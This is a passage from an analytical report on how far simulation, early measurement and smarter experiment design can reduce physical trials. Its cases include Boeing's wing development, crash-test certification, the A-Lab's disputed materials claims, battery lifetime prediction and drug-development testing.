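Each further requirement lowers the hit rate. If 16% of designs bind and half of those are developable, 8% meet both requirements, and a laboratory must test 36 designs instead of 18 for a 95% chance of at least one success. If only one in five of these also has the intended effect on cells, the rate drops to 1.6% and the number of designs rises to 186. The true number could be higher, because improving one property can worsen another. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* describes a conflict between binding the target and not sticking to other copies of the same protein, in proteins designed to bind the virus that causes Covid-19.

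The evidence on developability is encouraging but comes mainly from the companies that developed the models. Just over half of the designs that Nabla profiled met its core criteria. In *Drug-like antibody design against challenging targets with atomic precision*, a later study of Chai-2, more than 86% of full-length antibodies had strong developability profiles. *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* (2025) reports that another model's antibodies provoked little immune reaction in panels of human donors. Chai Discovery had estimated the risk of immune reactions only by computer.

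A design should also bind only its target. Chai Discovery tested 23 of its binders against proteins they weren't meant for, and only one showed any sign of binding. In a much larger test, NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* checked designs against 127 targets and found binders for 115, but every target also bound designs meant for other targets.

Few studies have measured what the designs do once they bind. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs*, by Kosonocky, Abel and colleagues, reports a competition to design proteins for CAR-T cells, immune cells that doctors engineer to attack cancers. The proteins had to recognise CD20, a marker on certain blood cells, and make the engineered cells multiply. Of 12,000 designs, 707 clearly did both, or about 6%. The teams' hit rates ran from 0.6% to 38.4%, so the best team would have needed seven designs for a 95% chance of a hit and the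 worst about 500. However, these cells were growing in a laboratory, and success there is still far from success in human trials.

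## Simulation in place of physical tests in engineering

Engineers can often predict how a design will behave before anyone builds it. Physicists worked out the equations for flowing air and bending metal in the nineteenth century, and a computer can apply them to a new wing or car. Biologists have no equation for predicting whether an immune cell will multiply once its new protein recognises a cancer.

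To simulate a crash with finite element analysis, an engineer divides a digital model of the car into small pieces. A program uses the laws of motion and the strength of each material to calculate how far every piece moves in a tiny fraction of a second, then repeats the calculation until the car has stopped. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) simulates airflow in much the same way, by dividing the space around an aircraft into cells.

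Some simulation inputs, such as the strength of a glued joint, have to be measured. Engineers therefore run some physical tests, adjust the uncertain inputs until the simulation matches the results, and then compare its predictions with further tests not used in the adjustment. This comparison gives an estimate of the simulation's error, which helps engineers decide whether a new design needs its own test.

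Suppose a wing must withstand 1.5 times the largest load expected in service, and a simulation predicts that it will break at 1.65 times that load. If the simulation's standard error is 0.05, the margin is three standard errors, and the wing has about a 1 in 740 chance of being too weak, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. If the standard error is 0.10, the chance is about 1 in 15. A physical test would yield about 0.015 bits of information in the first case and 0.35 bits in the second, so a test is most informative when the margin is small or the error is large. An aircraft maker may still run the test in the first case, because a weak wing could kill people.

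### Boeing's wings

Boeing has relied on flow simulations for decades. Ball (2008), in *Contributions of CFD to the 787*, reports that the company tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767, around 1980, and 11 for the 787, some 25 years later. Over the same period, the number of flow simulations rose about sixtyfold.

Boeing's figures for the number of wings it tested vary, perhaps because its engineers differ on what counts as a separate wing. Boeing (2003) reported more than 50 for the 767 and expected no more than a dozen for the 7E7, later named the 787. In the Council on Competitiveness' *Boeing Catches a Lift with High Performance Computing* (2009), Douglas Ball, then a chief engineer at the company, gave about 77 for the 767 and seven for recent models such as the 787 and 747-8. The reduction is at least fourfold by the 2003 figures and about elevenfold by Ball's.

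Ball also told the Council that wind-tunnel testing had fallen by only about half. If the number of wings fell to a seventh while testing halved, each wing received about 3.5 times as much testing as before. Simulation eliminated most of the poor designs, and Boeing examined the remaining ones more closely.

Engineers were also answering many more questions. Those working on the 707 in the 1950s could handle six or seven load cases (combinations of forces that the aircraft must survive), whereas by 2009 Boeing was simulating thousands. The number of tests per question must therefore have fallen by much more than half. Simulation doesn't explain the whole drop, because Boeing's designers had also learned from 25 more years of building wings.

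*The Impact of Computational Fluid Dynamics On Commercial Aircraft Development* (Ball, 2003) lists two engine installations, for the PW4098 and the GE90-115B, that Boeing designed using only CFD, with no tests in a wind tunnel. Testing each configuration there would have cost $150,000. Fitting a new engine to an existing aircraft is a favourable case for simulation because engineers already have plenty of measurements of similar installations.

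A wind tunnel test is also an imperfect substitute for flight. Airflow depends on the Reynolds number, which combines size, speed, density and viscosity. For the 777, Boeing tested models at Reynolds numbers of 3 to 16 million and extrapolated the results to cruising flight, where the number is 40 to 50 million. To replace the tunnel, a simulation has to predict the real aircraft's behavior at least as well as the tunnel does.

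### Crash tests

Carmakers publish fewer figures. According to Dassault Systèmes (2020), which sells simulation software, BMW developed the safety features of its 6 Series Gran Coupé without building crash prototypes. The company went straight from the digital design to the tools for mass production. As a final check, it crashed some of the first cars off the line, and the results closely matched the predictions.

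Markus Biewendt, Volkswagen's head of vehicle safety, describes a more modest change in Keysight's *VW to eliminate prototypes from crash testing*. He says the company had saved "some prototypes" over the years, but the number of crash types it had to consider had grown. In the version of the interview published by Automotive Testing Technology International, he says simulation lets engineers handle more complex scenarios with the same amount of testing. The number of cars crashed therefore shows little of simulation's benefit.

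Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars in Europe, uses simulation mainly to expand its assessments. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* explains that virtual tests and sled tests add more kinds of crash and occupant. A laboratory can't crash a new car for every combination of occupant size, age and crash speed.

A carmaker must first show that its model is accurate. The Euro NCAP (2025) protocol divides each injury measurement from the simulation and the physical test by its permitted limit, then compares the two ratios. If a chest sensor reads 60% of the limit in the physical test and 65% in the simulation, the ratios differ by 0.05. Dividing by the limit shows how serious an error is, since the same error in millimetres matters more when the limit is small.

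### A simulation as a starting guess

A simulation that isn't good enough to replace physical trials can still reduce their number. In the crossed-barrel study, the algorithm chose its designs without any physics. Gongora, Snapp and colleagues (2021), in *Using simulation to accelerate autonomous experimentation*, gave it a prior based on finite element analysis. The algorithm then had to learn only where the simulation was wrong:

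predicted result = simulated result + learned correction

The researchers first studied resilience, the energy a structure can absorb and still spring back. Finite element analysis predicts resilience well, and with the simulation the algorithm needed only a tenth as many experiments as without it. This comparison is more informative than most for self-driving laboratories because the simulation was the main difference between the two methods.

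Suppose an engineer expects a barrel to absorb 50 joules, give or take 20, and each test has a standard error of 10. Narrowing the uncertainty to 5 joules takes four tests. If a simulation is accurate to 5 joules, the engineer can skip all four.

The tenfold figure applies only to resilience. Toughness, the property in the original study, is harder to simulate, but *Using simulation to accelerate autonomous experimentation* reports that simulations still sped up learning, partly because they could predict a related property, the force at which a barrel starts to give way. Simulation saves the most trials on questions where the equations already work well and experiments are least needed.

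### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, 24 of them jointly with Britain, and stopped in September 1992. The government still needed to know that ageing weapons would work and would not explode by accident, so Congress set up what became the Stockpile Stewardship Program. Every year since the mid-1990s, the directors of the three weapons laboratories have assessed the stockpile and reported whether the country needs to resume explosive testing.

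They base this judgement on records of the old tests, inspections of stored weapons, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and supercomputer simulations. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser that recreates some of the conditions inside a nuclear explosion, cost about $3.5 billion to build. El Capitan, a supercomputer that the programme installed in 2024, cost about $600 million. The research and engineering behind the assessments costs roughly $3 billion a year. This is part of a weapons budget that was about $19 billion in 2024 and also covers manufacturing and refurbishment.

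The programme shows that simulation can replace an entire type of test for decades, even when a mistake would be extremely serious. But the laboratories run many smaller experiments in place of the explosions, so it doesn't show that simulation makes experiments unnecessary or cheap. They also started with 47 years of test results, and the designs in the stockpile stay close to those they had tested, so a country without such an archive couldn't achieve the same confidence with the same computer.

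### When testing is cheaper than thinking

Avoiding a physical test isn't always worth the effort. SpaceX flew its Starship rocket eleven times between April 2023 and October 2025, and lost the upper stage before the planned end of the flight in six of them. The company expected losses. It already has the next vehicles under construction when one flies, and each flight produces data on heating, vibration and engine failures that would be hard to calculate. A test vehicle costs around $100 million by outside estimates.

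NASA's Curiosity rover cost about $2.5 billion, and Earth and Mars line up for a launch only every 26 months. Its engineers couldn't rehearse the whole landing on Earth, where gravity is 2.6 times stronger than on Mars and the air is about a hundred times denser. They tested the parachute, radar and other parts separately and simulated the complete descent many times. In August 2012 the rover landed safely on the first attempt.

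Europe's Schiaparelli lander, which also relied on simulated descents, crashed on Mars in 2016. It swung under its parachute more violently than the models had predicted, which overloaded a motion sensor for about a second. As a result, the lander's computer calculated that it was below ground and released the parachute while it was still kilometres up. The European Space Agency's inquiry blamed poor modelling of the parachute, among other failings. Extensive simulation reduces the number of physical trials, but even thousands of runs can fail to reveal an error in an assumption they all share.

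Aircraft companies face the same trade-off. Ball's 2003 slides compare the cost of the first simulation with that of all the later ones. A wind-tunnel model is expensive to build, but each further reading is cheap. Suppose the model costs $150,000 and each reading $20, while a simulation costs $100. For 100 flight conditions, simulation costs $10,000 and the tunnel $152,000. For 30,000 conditions, simulation costs $3 million and the tunnel $750,000. As computing gets cheaper, simulation becomes the less expensive option for larger numbers of conditions, so a company might be right to run a test one year and replace it with simulation the next.

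### Which limits more computing relieves

Air near a wing breaks up into eddies, some far smaller than the cells of any practical simulation. The usual method, RANS, estimates their average effect. It works well in cruise, where air flows smoothly over the wing, but poorly near a stall, when the air separates from the surface. A more detailed method, large eddy simulation, calculates the bigger eddies and estimates only the small ones. Juan Alonso, an aerospace engineer at Stanford University, told the journalist Keith Button around 2022 that the two methods' estimates of a wing's maximum lift can differ by 10% to 15%. Stall speed, the lowest speed at which the wing can support the aircraft, varies inversely with the square root of maximum lift, so this is a difference of about 5% to 8% in predicted stall speed.

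In 2011 a Gulfstream G650 stalled just after lifting off on a test flight, and all four people aboard died. American investigators concluded that Gulfstream could have recognised that its target take-off speed was too low if it had first checked the speed with a simulation or other physical analysis.

More computing power helps with simulating turbulence. A RANS simulation of a whole aircraft in cruise takes two to four hours on 500 processor cores, and a large eddy simulation takes ten times as long. Near a stall, large eddy simulation needs 10,000 to 100,000 cores. Alonso expected purpose-built chips eventually to run such programs 3,000 times faster, which would cut a 48-hour simulation to under a minute. Calculating every eddy around an airliner would still take far too much computing, since the amount needed rises roughly with the cube of the Reynolds number.

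Quantum chemistry has a similar problem. Physicists know the equation for the electrons in a molecule, but the computing needed to solve it exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so chemists use approximations. A widely trusted one takes about 128 times as much computing when the molecule doubles in size. Approximations that need less computing are often wrong by 3 kilocalories per mole, and at room temperature an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes its predicted speed about 160-fold. Faster computers let chemists use the trusted approximation on molecules that are only slightly larger.

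Simulations of fracture and wear often lack information about the object itself. Two parts made from the same drawing can have different microscopic flaws, and a crack may start at the worst one. A faster computer can simulate how a known crack grows in more detail, but somebody has to find the crack first. Engineers get this information by inspecting parts and breaking samples.

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days and begins at a hundredth of the largest error a user can accept. The forecast is then useful for about 13 days. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately adds less than a week, and no amount of computing can replace the missing measurement. This limit doesn't apply to many engineering questions because they concern averages. For example, an engineer who wants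 to know how often gusts will strain a wing doesn't need to predict any particular gust.

Physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that there is a more general barrier. He says some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that even with the exact rules, the only way to learn what they will do is to work through every step. Greater intelligence can't find a shortcut, because none exists. Other aspects of these systems do have shortcuts, and most successful science concerns those.

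Irreducibility is a weaker argument for physical experiments than it may seem, because it doesn't prevent a computer from working through the steps faster than nature does, even though none can be skipped. If engineers know the rules and the starting state, a computer that runs a thousand times faster than the real system can simulate a thousand hours of its behaviour in one hour. Kelly's ageing cells are a harder case, mainly because nobody knows all the rules.

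### Fast approximations built with AI

A neural network trained on many finished simulations can estimate the result of a new one without running the simulator. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running such a model daily alongside its physics-based one. The centre reported gains of up to 20% on some measures and about a thousandfold reduction in energy use per forecast. The network learned from decades of past weather, reconstructed by combining observations with a physical model, and it still takes its starting conditions from the conventional system.

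Chemists are also training neural networks to approximate quantum calculations. In May 2025, Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, a dataset of more than 100 million calculations that took six billion processor hours, or up to 60 hours each on average. Networks trained on such data can produce similar results about 10,000 times faster. But the calculations use one of the faster approximations, so the networks reproduce its errors and add some of their own.

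Wolfram tested how well a neural network can learn shortcuts for simulating a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change by a simple rule. After training on 32 million examples, the network predicted the simple patterns correctly but only the rough outline of the complicated ones. A designer could safely use such a network to discard bad candidates, but would need the full simulator or a physical test near the point where a part fails.

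Faster simulation would still be valuable. In 2003, Ball wanted to run 50 flow calculations a second, enough to "fly" a simulated aircraft directly, when a single calculation took ten hours. That required a 1.8-million-fold speedup, far beyond even the chips that Alonso later imagined. Fast approximations could let a planner compare millions of designs before choosing one to build, but they can't replace the measurements that show whether the underlying simulator is right.

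In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, turbulence researcher Karthik Duraisamy guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what slows commercial aviation. Even if that part took no time, progress would be only about 1.4 times faster (1 ÷ 0.7). Duraisamy calls the estimate simplistic, and it depends on how many physical tests simulation could eventually replace. If regulators accepted simulations for half of the remaining 70%, the maximum speedup would rise to about 2.9 times.

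### Why regulators still want tests

The U.S. Code of Federal Regulations' *Proof of structure* allows a manufacturer to prove an aircraft's strength by analysis only if "experience has shown this method to be reliable" for that kind of structure. Otherwise the manufacturer must run tests. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.307-1*, notes that the basic intent of the rule has not changed since the early 1940s. An improved version of an old metal wing may therefore need little testing, while a wing made of a new material needs tests to show that analysis is reliable for it.

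The wing of Boeing's 787 is made largely of carbon-fibre composite. Air & Space's *Then & Now* describes how the company loaded a 50-foot section of it to the required 1.5 times the greatest expected load, then increased the load until the section broke. In May 2009, however, a test on a complete airframe revealed excessive strain where the wings join the body, a problem that the analysis had missed and that the test on a section of wing could not have revealed. Boeing had to reinforce the joint, and the first flight slipped from June to December.

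The main obstacle to replacing more tests is estimating a simulation's error. Alonso told Button that regulators need to know the margin of error, and that methods for calculating it were not yet ready. Alonso's safety standard is a 99.9999% to 99.99999% probability of meeting the requirement. For the example wing predicted to break at 1.65, reaching even the lower figure would take a standard error of about 0.03. Physical tests alone couldn't demonstrate the lower figure either, since that would take about three million trials without a failure. Alonso therefore asks only that a simulation be as good as the flight test it replaces.

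Regulators accept simulation most readily for small changes to an approved aircraft. A draft revision of the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* covers aircraft fitted with a new external part, which could disturb the airflow and shake the tail at high speed. Until now, the manufacturer could rule this out only by comparing the aircraft with similar designs or by flying it at its maximum dive speed. Under the draft, a validated airflow simulation may replace that dangerous flight, though a pilot should still fly the aircraft up to its normal maximum speed. New designs must still go through the full test.

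If the new part causes no shock waves or separated airflow, a simulation could match the measurements without being able to predict either, so the match would not be strong evidence that the simulation is good. In the draft, the FAA therefore wants the maker to compare the simulation with another aircraft shape that does produce these effects, and to agree on the test cases beforehand.

Other regulators are also moving toward accepting simulation in place of physical tests. In February, BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026) announced that the company was the first carmaker in Germany to replace some of the physical crash tests required for approval with officially recognised simulations. In September, EUROCAE's *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL* (2026) introduced a European industry standard for aircraft that take off vertically. It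 describes how simulated flights with a real pilot at the controls can replace some or all of the flight tests of their handling.

Rob Gregg, Boeing's chief aerodynamicist for commercial aircraft, told Button that simulation could eventually replace half of the conditions that test pilots now fly in large airliners. Certification flying usually takes 12 to 18 months, so this would save six to nine months if the time fell in proportion.

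## Shortening a trial, running trials side by side, and measuring early

When neither calculation nor old data can replace a physical test, researchers have to run it and wait for the result. Kelly's argument depends on that wait. But a sample often sits idle for much of a trial until a person or machine is available, and researchers can sometimes speed up the process itself or measure its outcome early.

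### What sets the length of a trial

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is a robotic laboratory that makes new powders by mixing ingredients and baking them. According to Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, a machine mixes the ingredients for 9 minutes. A furnace then heats them, slowly at first so that certain ingredients react before they evaporate, and keeps them at the final temperature for four hours. After the powder cools, an X-ray machine scans it for 8 minutes to identify what has formed.

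At the reported heating rates, reaching 1,000 degrees takes about three hours, so each sample needs seven hours in the furnace before it starts to cool. Making the mixing and scanning instant would save only 17 minutes. Robots save more by working at night and at weekends. If a person runs the furnace and a sample is ready at six on Friday evening, it sits for 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning, which is nine times as long as its time in the furnace.

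The seven hours can also be shortened. For two powders to react, atoms have to diffuse from one grain into another, and the time this takes grows with the square of the distance. Halving the grain size therefore cuts the time to about a quarter. Heat also speeds up many slow processes. If a plastic ages twice as fast for every 10 degrees of warming, a test that takes a year at 25 degrees takes 23 days at 65. But the result is misleading if the extra heat causes damage that never happens in normal use, so researchers have to check the short test against a few long ones.

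Cutting a trial too short can make it fail. The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its 57 target materials, and Szymanski and colleagues attribute 11 of those failures to slow reactions. They later reground the products by hand and baked them again at higher temperatures, which produced two more of the targets. They also say holding the samples at temperature for longer than four hours could have given purer products.

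Researchers can sometimes replace the slow step. *Inside a Self-Driving Lab for Materials Discovery* describes a search for organic molecules that could work in lasers. Labs usually make thin films of such molecules by evaporating them in a vacuum, which takes a lot of pumping and then a slow deposition. The team instead dissolved the molecules and spread the liquid by spinning, so it designed molecules that dissolve easily. Calculations cut 252 candidates to 51, and the robots could make, purify and measure about 15 a day, compared with days or weeks per molecule by hand. This method ruled out any good laser molecule that doesn't dissolve, and the long-term stability of the finished devices still needs testing.

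### The fewest trials or the shortest time

Suppose a coating fails above a certain temperature, and an engineer wants to know which of 1,000 narrow intervals contains that temperature. A trial at the boundary between two intervals shows whether the failure temperature is above or below that boundary. Testing one boundary at a time takes ten rounds, as with the mixed samples from the 1,000 bottles. Testing nine boundaries at a time divides the range into ten parts, so three rounds are enough. Testing all 999 boundaries at once takes one round.

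The table is based on 14-day rounds, each with a 10-day test and 4 days of deliberation, as in the example at the start of the report.

| Trials per round | Rounds | Total trials | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 140 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 70 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 42 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 28 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 14 |

Running all the trials at once is fastest, but it takes a hundred times as many trials as running them one at a time, which is slowest. Results from one trial can't guide the choice of others in the same round, so each trial provides less information. The average falls from almost 1 bit per trial when they are run one at a time to 0.37 bits in rounds of nine and 0.01 bits when they are all run together.

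The best plan depends on what trials and delays cost. If each trial costs $100 and each day costs $100, rounds of nine are the cheapest option in the table at $6,900, compared with $15,000 for testing one at a time and $101,300 for testing everything at once. Faster reasoning makes small rounds more attractive, because removing deliberation saves 40 days over ten rounds but only 4 days over one round.

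Running trials side by side raises a laboratory's output without bringing any single result sooner. The A-Lab's four furnaces held eight samples each. With all of them full, seven hours of baking works out at 13 minutes per sample, but each result still took more than seven hours to reach the planning algorithm. When its early recipes failed, the lab baked a set of ingredients at 300 degrees below the predicted temperature, then tried again 100 degrees hotter each time until the target formed. That could take four bakes in a row, however many furnaces the lab had. Baking at all four temperatures at once would shorten the process, but it would waste samples whenever one of the lower temperatures worked.

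An algorithm predicted the best temperature for each recipe, but the A-Lab used the average of these temperatures for all the early recipes for a given target so that they could share a furnace. Some recipes therefore ran hotter or cooler than the algorithm recommended.

The A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, or about 21 a day. Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* reports that the lab has eight furnaces and a capacity of up to 200 samples a day. At the settings above, reaching that capacity would mean filling every furnace three times a day and leaving less than an hour for each load to cool, so the figure can only apply to quicker recipes.

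### Predicting a battery's lifetime from its first cycles

A battery's cycle life is usually defined as the number of times it can charge and discharge before its capacity falls to 80% of the rated value. Measuring it can take months or years. *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* (Severson, Attia et al., 2019) showed that data from the first 100 cycles can be enough to predict cycle life.

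They ran 124 commercial lithium-ion cells to the end of their lives, using 72 fast-charging methods. The cells lasted between 150 and 2,300 cycles. Capacity was almost useless as an early warning, since 81% of the cells could hold slightly more charge after 100 cycles than at the start, so the team examined how the voltage fell during each discharge. They subtracted the cycle 10 curve from the cycle 100 curve and calculated how unevenly the curve had shifted. Cells with a more uneven shift had shorter lives.

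A formula using only this number predicted the lifetimes of 40 more cells, which the team tested after building the model, with an average error of about 11%. Assuming every cell would last as long as the average cell in the training data gave an error of 36%. In the published version, Severson and colleagues report an error of 9.1% for their best model. Another model, using only the first five cycles, sorted cells into two groups by lifetime and got 4.9% of them wrong.

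The likely explanation is that the negative electrode in these cells is bigger than it needs to be. As it loses material, the voltage curve changes, but the capacity doesn't, because there is still enough room for all the lithium. When there is no longer enough room, lithium builds up as metal and the capacity drops quickly. The damage can therefore be measured long before it affects the battery's performance, using only the voltage and current that ordinary test equipment records.

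In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) used this method to search for the best way to charge a cell in ten minutes. They had 224 candidates and equipment that could test 48 cells at a time. Running a cell to failure took about 40 days, so testing every candidate three times would have taken 14 rounds, or 560 days. Instead, they stopped each trial after 100 cycles, which took four days, and predicted the cell's lifetime. They then used Bayesian optimisation to choose the next 48 trials. The search took four rounds, or 16 days.

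This is 35 times faster. Shorter trials account for a factor of 10 and fewer rounds for a factor of 3.5. As with many self-driving laboratories, the factor of 3.5 is measured against testing everything, which a good engineer might not do. The factor of 10 doesn't have this weakness, because without shorter trials any planner would have to wait 40 days for each result.

To check the predictions, the team ran nine of the charging methods to failure, with five cells each. The search had put 33 of the 36 possible pairs of methods in the right order. The predicted lifetimes were generally too long, probably because these cells had spent more time in storage. This didn't matter much for choosing between methods, because the search needed good predictive validity, meaning that the early test ranks candidates in nearly the same order as the final outcome. The three methods the search recommended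 lasted 895 cycles on average, compared with 728 for those based on earlier research.

Attia and colleagues also used these results to compare search strategies. Random choice with full-length tests needed about 7,700 battery-hours to find a good method, while early prediction with Bayesian optimisation needed 500. Early prediction accounted for most of the reduction in this small comparison. Random choice did about as well as Bayesian optimisation when the budget was small.

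The 16 days don't include the time spent gathering the training data, which came from 41 cells that had already run to failure. A laboratory starting without such data would need roughly 40 more days, or about 56 in total. That is still about a tenth of the 560 days, and later searches on the same kind of cell could reuse the data.

### When the battery is a new type

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, tried to evaluate a new type of battery cell without running any to failure. They trained a system on public data from small cylindrical cells, then used it to predict the lifetimes of 123 large, flat cells with different materials. The system fits a physical model to data from a cell's first 50 cycles to estimate 14 properties that it can compare across designs. It needed this early data from only 51% of the cells and predicted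 the lifetimes of the rest from how they would be charged and discharged.

The average error was 7.2%. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the evaluation would take 33 days instead of 1,333. Three of them work for the battery maker Farasis Energy, which gave them access to five years of industrial tests. They also counted a cell as finished when its capacity fell to 90% instead of 80%, so the system didn't have to predict as far ahead.

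Other models have done much worse on unfamiliar batteries. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025) tested an earlier model, BatLiNet, which was trained on data from a single lithium-ion chemistry. Its average error was 50% or more on six of 12 data sets. The paper's own model, PBT, was trained on 13 lithium-ion data sets and had an average error of about 15% on cells it hadn't seen. But it too made large errors when applied directly to sodium-ion, zinc-ion and large industrial lithium-ion cells.

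Further training on a limited number of cells of each new type solved much of the problem. PBT's errors were then 19% to 42% lower than those of the best competing model. But those cells first needed full-length tests, so a new chemistry still requires some long trials.

A prediction can also fail on a familiar type of cell if the cell ages in an unfamiliar way. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that one cell from Severson and colleagues' data set lost a tenth of its capacity in 100 cycles, while the fastest-ageing cell in the training data took 214. Every method tested was less accurate on the unusual cell. This is a problem for battery designers, who are often looking for a cell that ages unusually slowly.

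*Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries* (2026) shows that cells that are supposed to be identical can have very different lifetimes. It also finds that observing more early cycles makes predictions more accurate, so a more accurate prediction takes longer to get. Irregular use outside the laboratory makes prediction harder still, according to *Chemistry-aware battery degradation prediction under simulated real-world cyclic protocols* (2025).

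### Mixing rough and exact measurements

A battery test that stops after four days gives a rough measurement of something that takes 40 days to measure exactly. Multi-fidelity search combines rough and exact measurements in one model. It usually starts with rough measurements of many candidates and exact measurements of a few of them, to estimate how the two kinds of result are related. It then uses exact measurements for candidates that look promising but are still uncertain.

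How much a cheap measurement helps depends on its correlation, ρ, with the expensive one. If both follow bell curves, then

remaining uncertainty = original uncertainty × √(1 − ρ²)

Suppose the strengths of some new alloys vary by about 100 megapascals, and a hardness test, which presses a hard point into the surface, gives a quick estimate of strength. If the correlation between hardness and strength is 0.9, the test reduces the uncertainty to 44 megapascals, but if the correlation is 0.5, it reduces it only to 87. Repeating the test wouldn't remove the remaining uncertainty, because some of it comes from features that hardness doesn't reveal, such as the hidden pores that Hur and Lee mention.

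Suppose there are 100 alloys, a hardness test costs $10 and pulling a sample apart costs $200. Pulling apart a sample of every alloy would cost $20,000. Testing the hardness of all 100 and then pulling apart only the ten hardest would cost $3,000. If the correlation between hardness and strength were 0.9, the strongest alloy would be among those ten about 95% of the time, but if it were 0.5, only about half the time. The second plan saves money by replacing expensive trials with cheap ones, but it uses 110 trials instead of 100.

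A better early measurement can help as much as a better search algorithm. Attia and colleagues compared their battery predictor with general-purpose methods that extrapolate the capacity curve. Their predictor worked better because it also used voltage, where the early signs of damage appear.

### Testing many changes at once

A single trial can also test several changes together. Suppose a chemist wants to know how three additives, A, B and C, affect the strength of a glue. The obvious plan is to test the plain glue and then each additive separately. With the same four trials, the chemist could instead test A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together. The effect of A is then

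effect of A = average of (A, ABC) − average of (B, C)

B and C are each present in one mixture on each side of the subtraction, so their effects cancel out. The same four results also give the effects of B and C. Every estimate uses all four trials, whereas changing one additive at a time uses only two trials per estimate and would need eight in total to be as precise. The advantage grows with the number of additives. With seven additives, eight well-chosen mixtures are as informative as 32 trials that change one at a time.

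This works only if the effects add up. If A and B strengthen the glue only when used together, only the last mixture will be strong, and all three additives will seem helpful, including C. The chemist can find the mistake by running more trials, but has to suspect it first.

Biologists pool experiments on a much larger scale. In a pooled genetic screen, they grow millions of cells together. Each cell has one of thousands of genes switched off and carries a stretch of DNA that identifies that gene. The biologists add a drug, wait a couple of weeks and count the identifying stretches. If a stretch has become rare, switching off its gene probably made cells more vulnerable to the drug. One culture can replace thousands of separate cultures, although the cells grow no faster. The method can miss genes that work by sending signals to neighbouring cells, because those genes still work in the neighbours,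 which can supply the signal.

### The A-Lab's disputed materials

The original version of the A-Lab paper reported that the lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the published X-ray patterns and concluded that none of the materials was new. They counted 36 products as claimed successes and found errors in the analysis of 35.

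Leeman and colleagues judged that the calculated X-ray pattern fitted the measured one very badly in half of the 36 cases. The most common error, which they found in 24 cases, was in how the atoms were arranged. The targets came from a database of calculated crystals in which different metals occupy separate positions in a regular pattern. In real crystals, two metals often share the same positions at random, and chemists already knew many of these disordered versions. For example, five of the A-Lab's products were probably lead and antimony compounds that chemists had described in the 1980s.

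If the two versions would produce the same X-ray pattern, a scan can't show which one formed, even if it is repeated on a hundred samples. In other cases the scan could have shown this. For example, the ordered version of one compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen should have produced an extra peak, but that peak was missing from the measured pattern. Leeman and colleagues say that a laboratory claiming a new material must also test whether known materials could explain the evidence.

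In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues acknowledged that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. They had meant that the materials were new to the A-Lab's prediction system, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one target that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes out of 57. Independent reviewers checked the reanalysis by hand, which confirmed 36 of these and left four inconclusive.

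The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so its 36 confirmed successes don't settle the dispute in the A-Lab's favour. It also says that many of the targets had earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions. The algorithms that proposed the first recipes hadn't been given those reports, so the experiment was still a reasonable test of whether they could find recipes. But a chemist who wanted one of those materials might have found a recipe in the literature without running any trials.

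The A-Lab's results contain some evidence that planning can reduce trials. Models trained on published recipes found 30 of the 36 successful ones. When the models' recipes failed, another algorithm used what the laboratory had learned about which pairs of ingredients react. If a new recipe would pass through the same intermediate products as an earlier one, the algorithm could skip the hotter bakes, because the earlier trial had already shown how the reaction would continue. This cut the number of possible experiments by up to 80% for some targets. The algorithm found better recipes for nine targets, six of which had previously yielded nothing. But only 30% of the 353 recipes produced their target, and nobody gave the same targets to a chemist for comparison.

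Automation also moved some of the work to checking results at the end. If an expert needs half a day to check one claimed success by hand, checking 40 takes 20 working days, longer than the robots took to run all the experiments. Leeman and colleagues consider automatic analysis of these X-ray patterns too unreliable to replace such checks.

The laboratory is installing a furnace that will follow reactions as they happen, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. Researchers currently see only what went in and what came out. Watching the whole reaction could show whether a bake needs two hours or ten, and which intermediate product is delaying it. The A-Lab's software would also have to interpret much more data correctly.

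## Drug development: weak laboratory tests and long clinical trials

A battery test can be stopped after four days because the early voltage readings predict the battery's lifetime well. Drug developers rarely have such a good early test. They first test compounds on proteins, cells and animals, yet about nine in ten drugs that then enter clinical trials fail. Medicine is therefore the hardest case for the claim that planning can replace trials.

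Drugs usually go through three phases of testing in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives figures for each phase from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase I checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase II tests for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients. Phase III compares the drug with the alternatives in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. In the terms used so far, each patient is one trial and a whole clinical trial is one round.

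### More candidates or a better test

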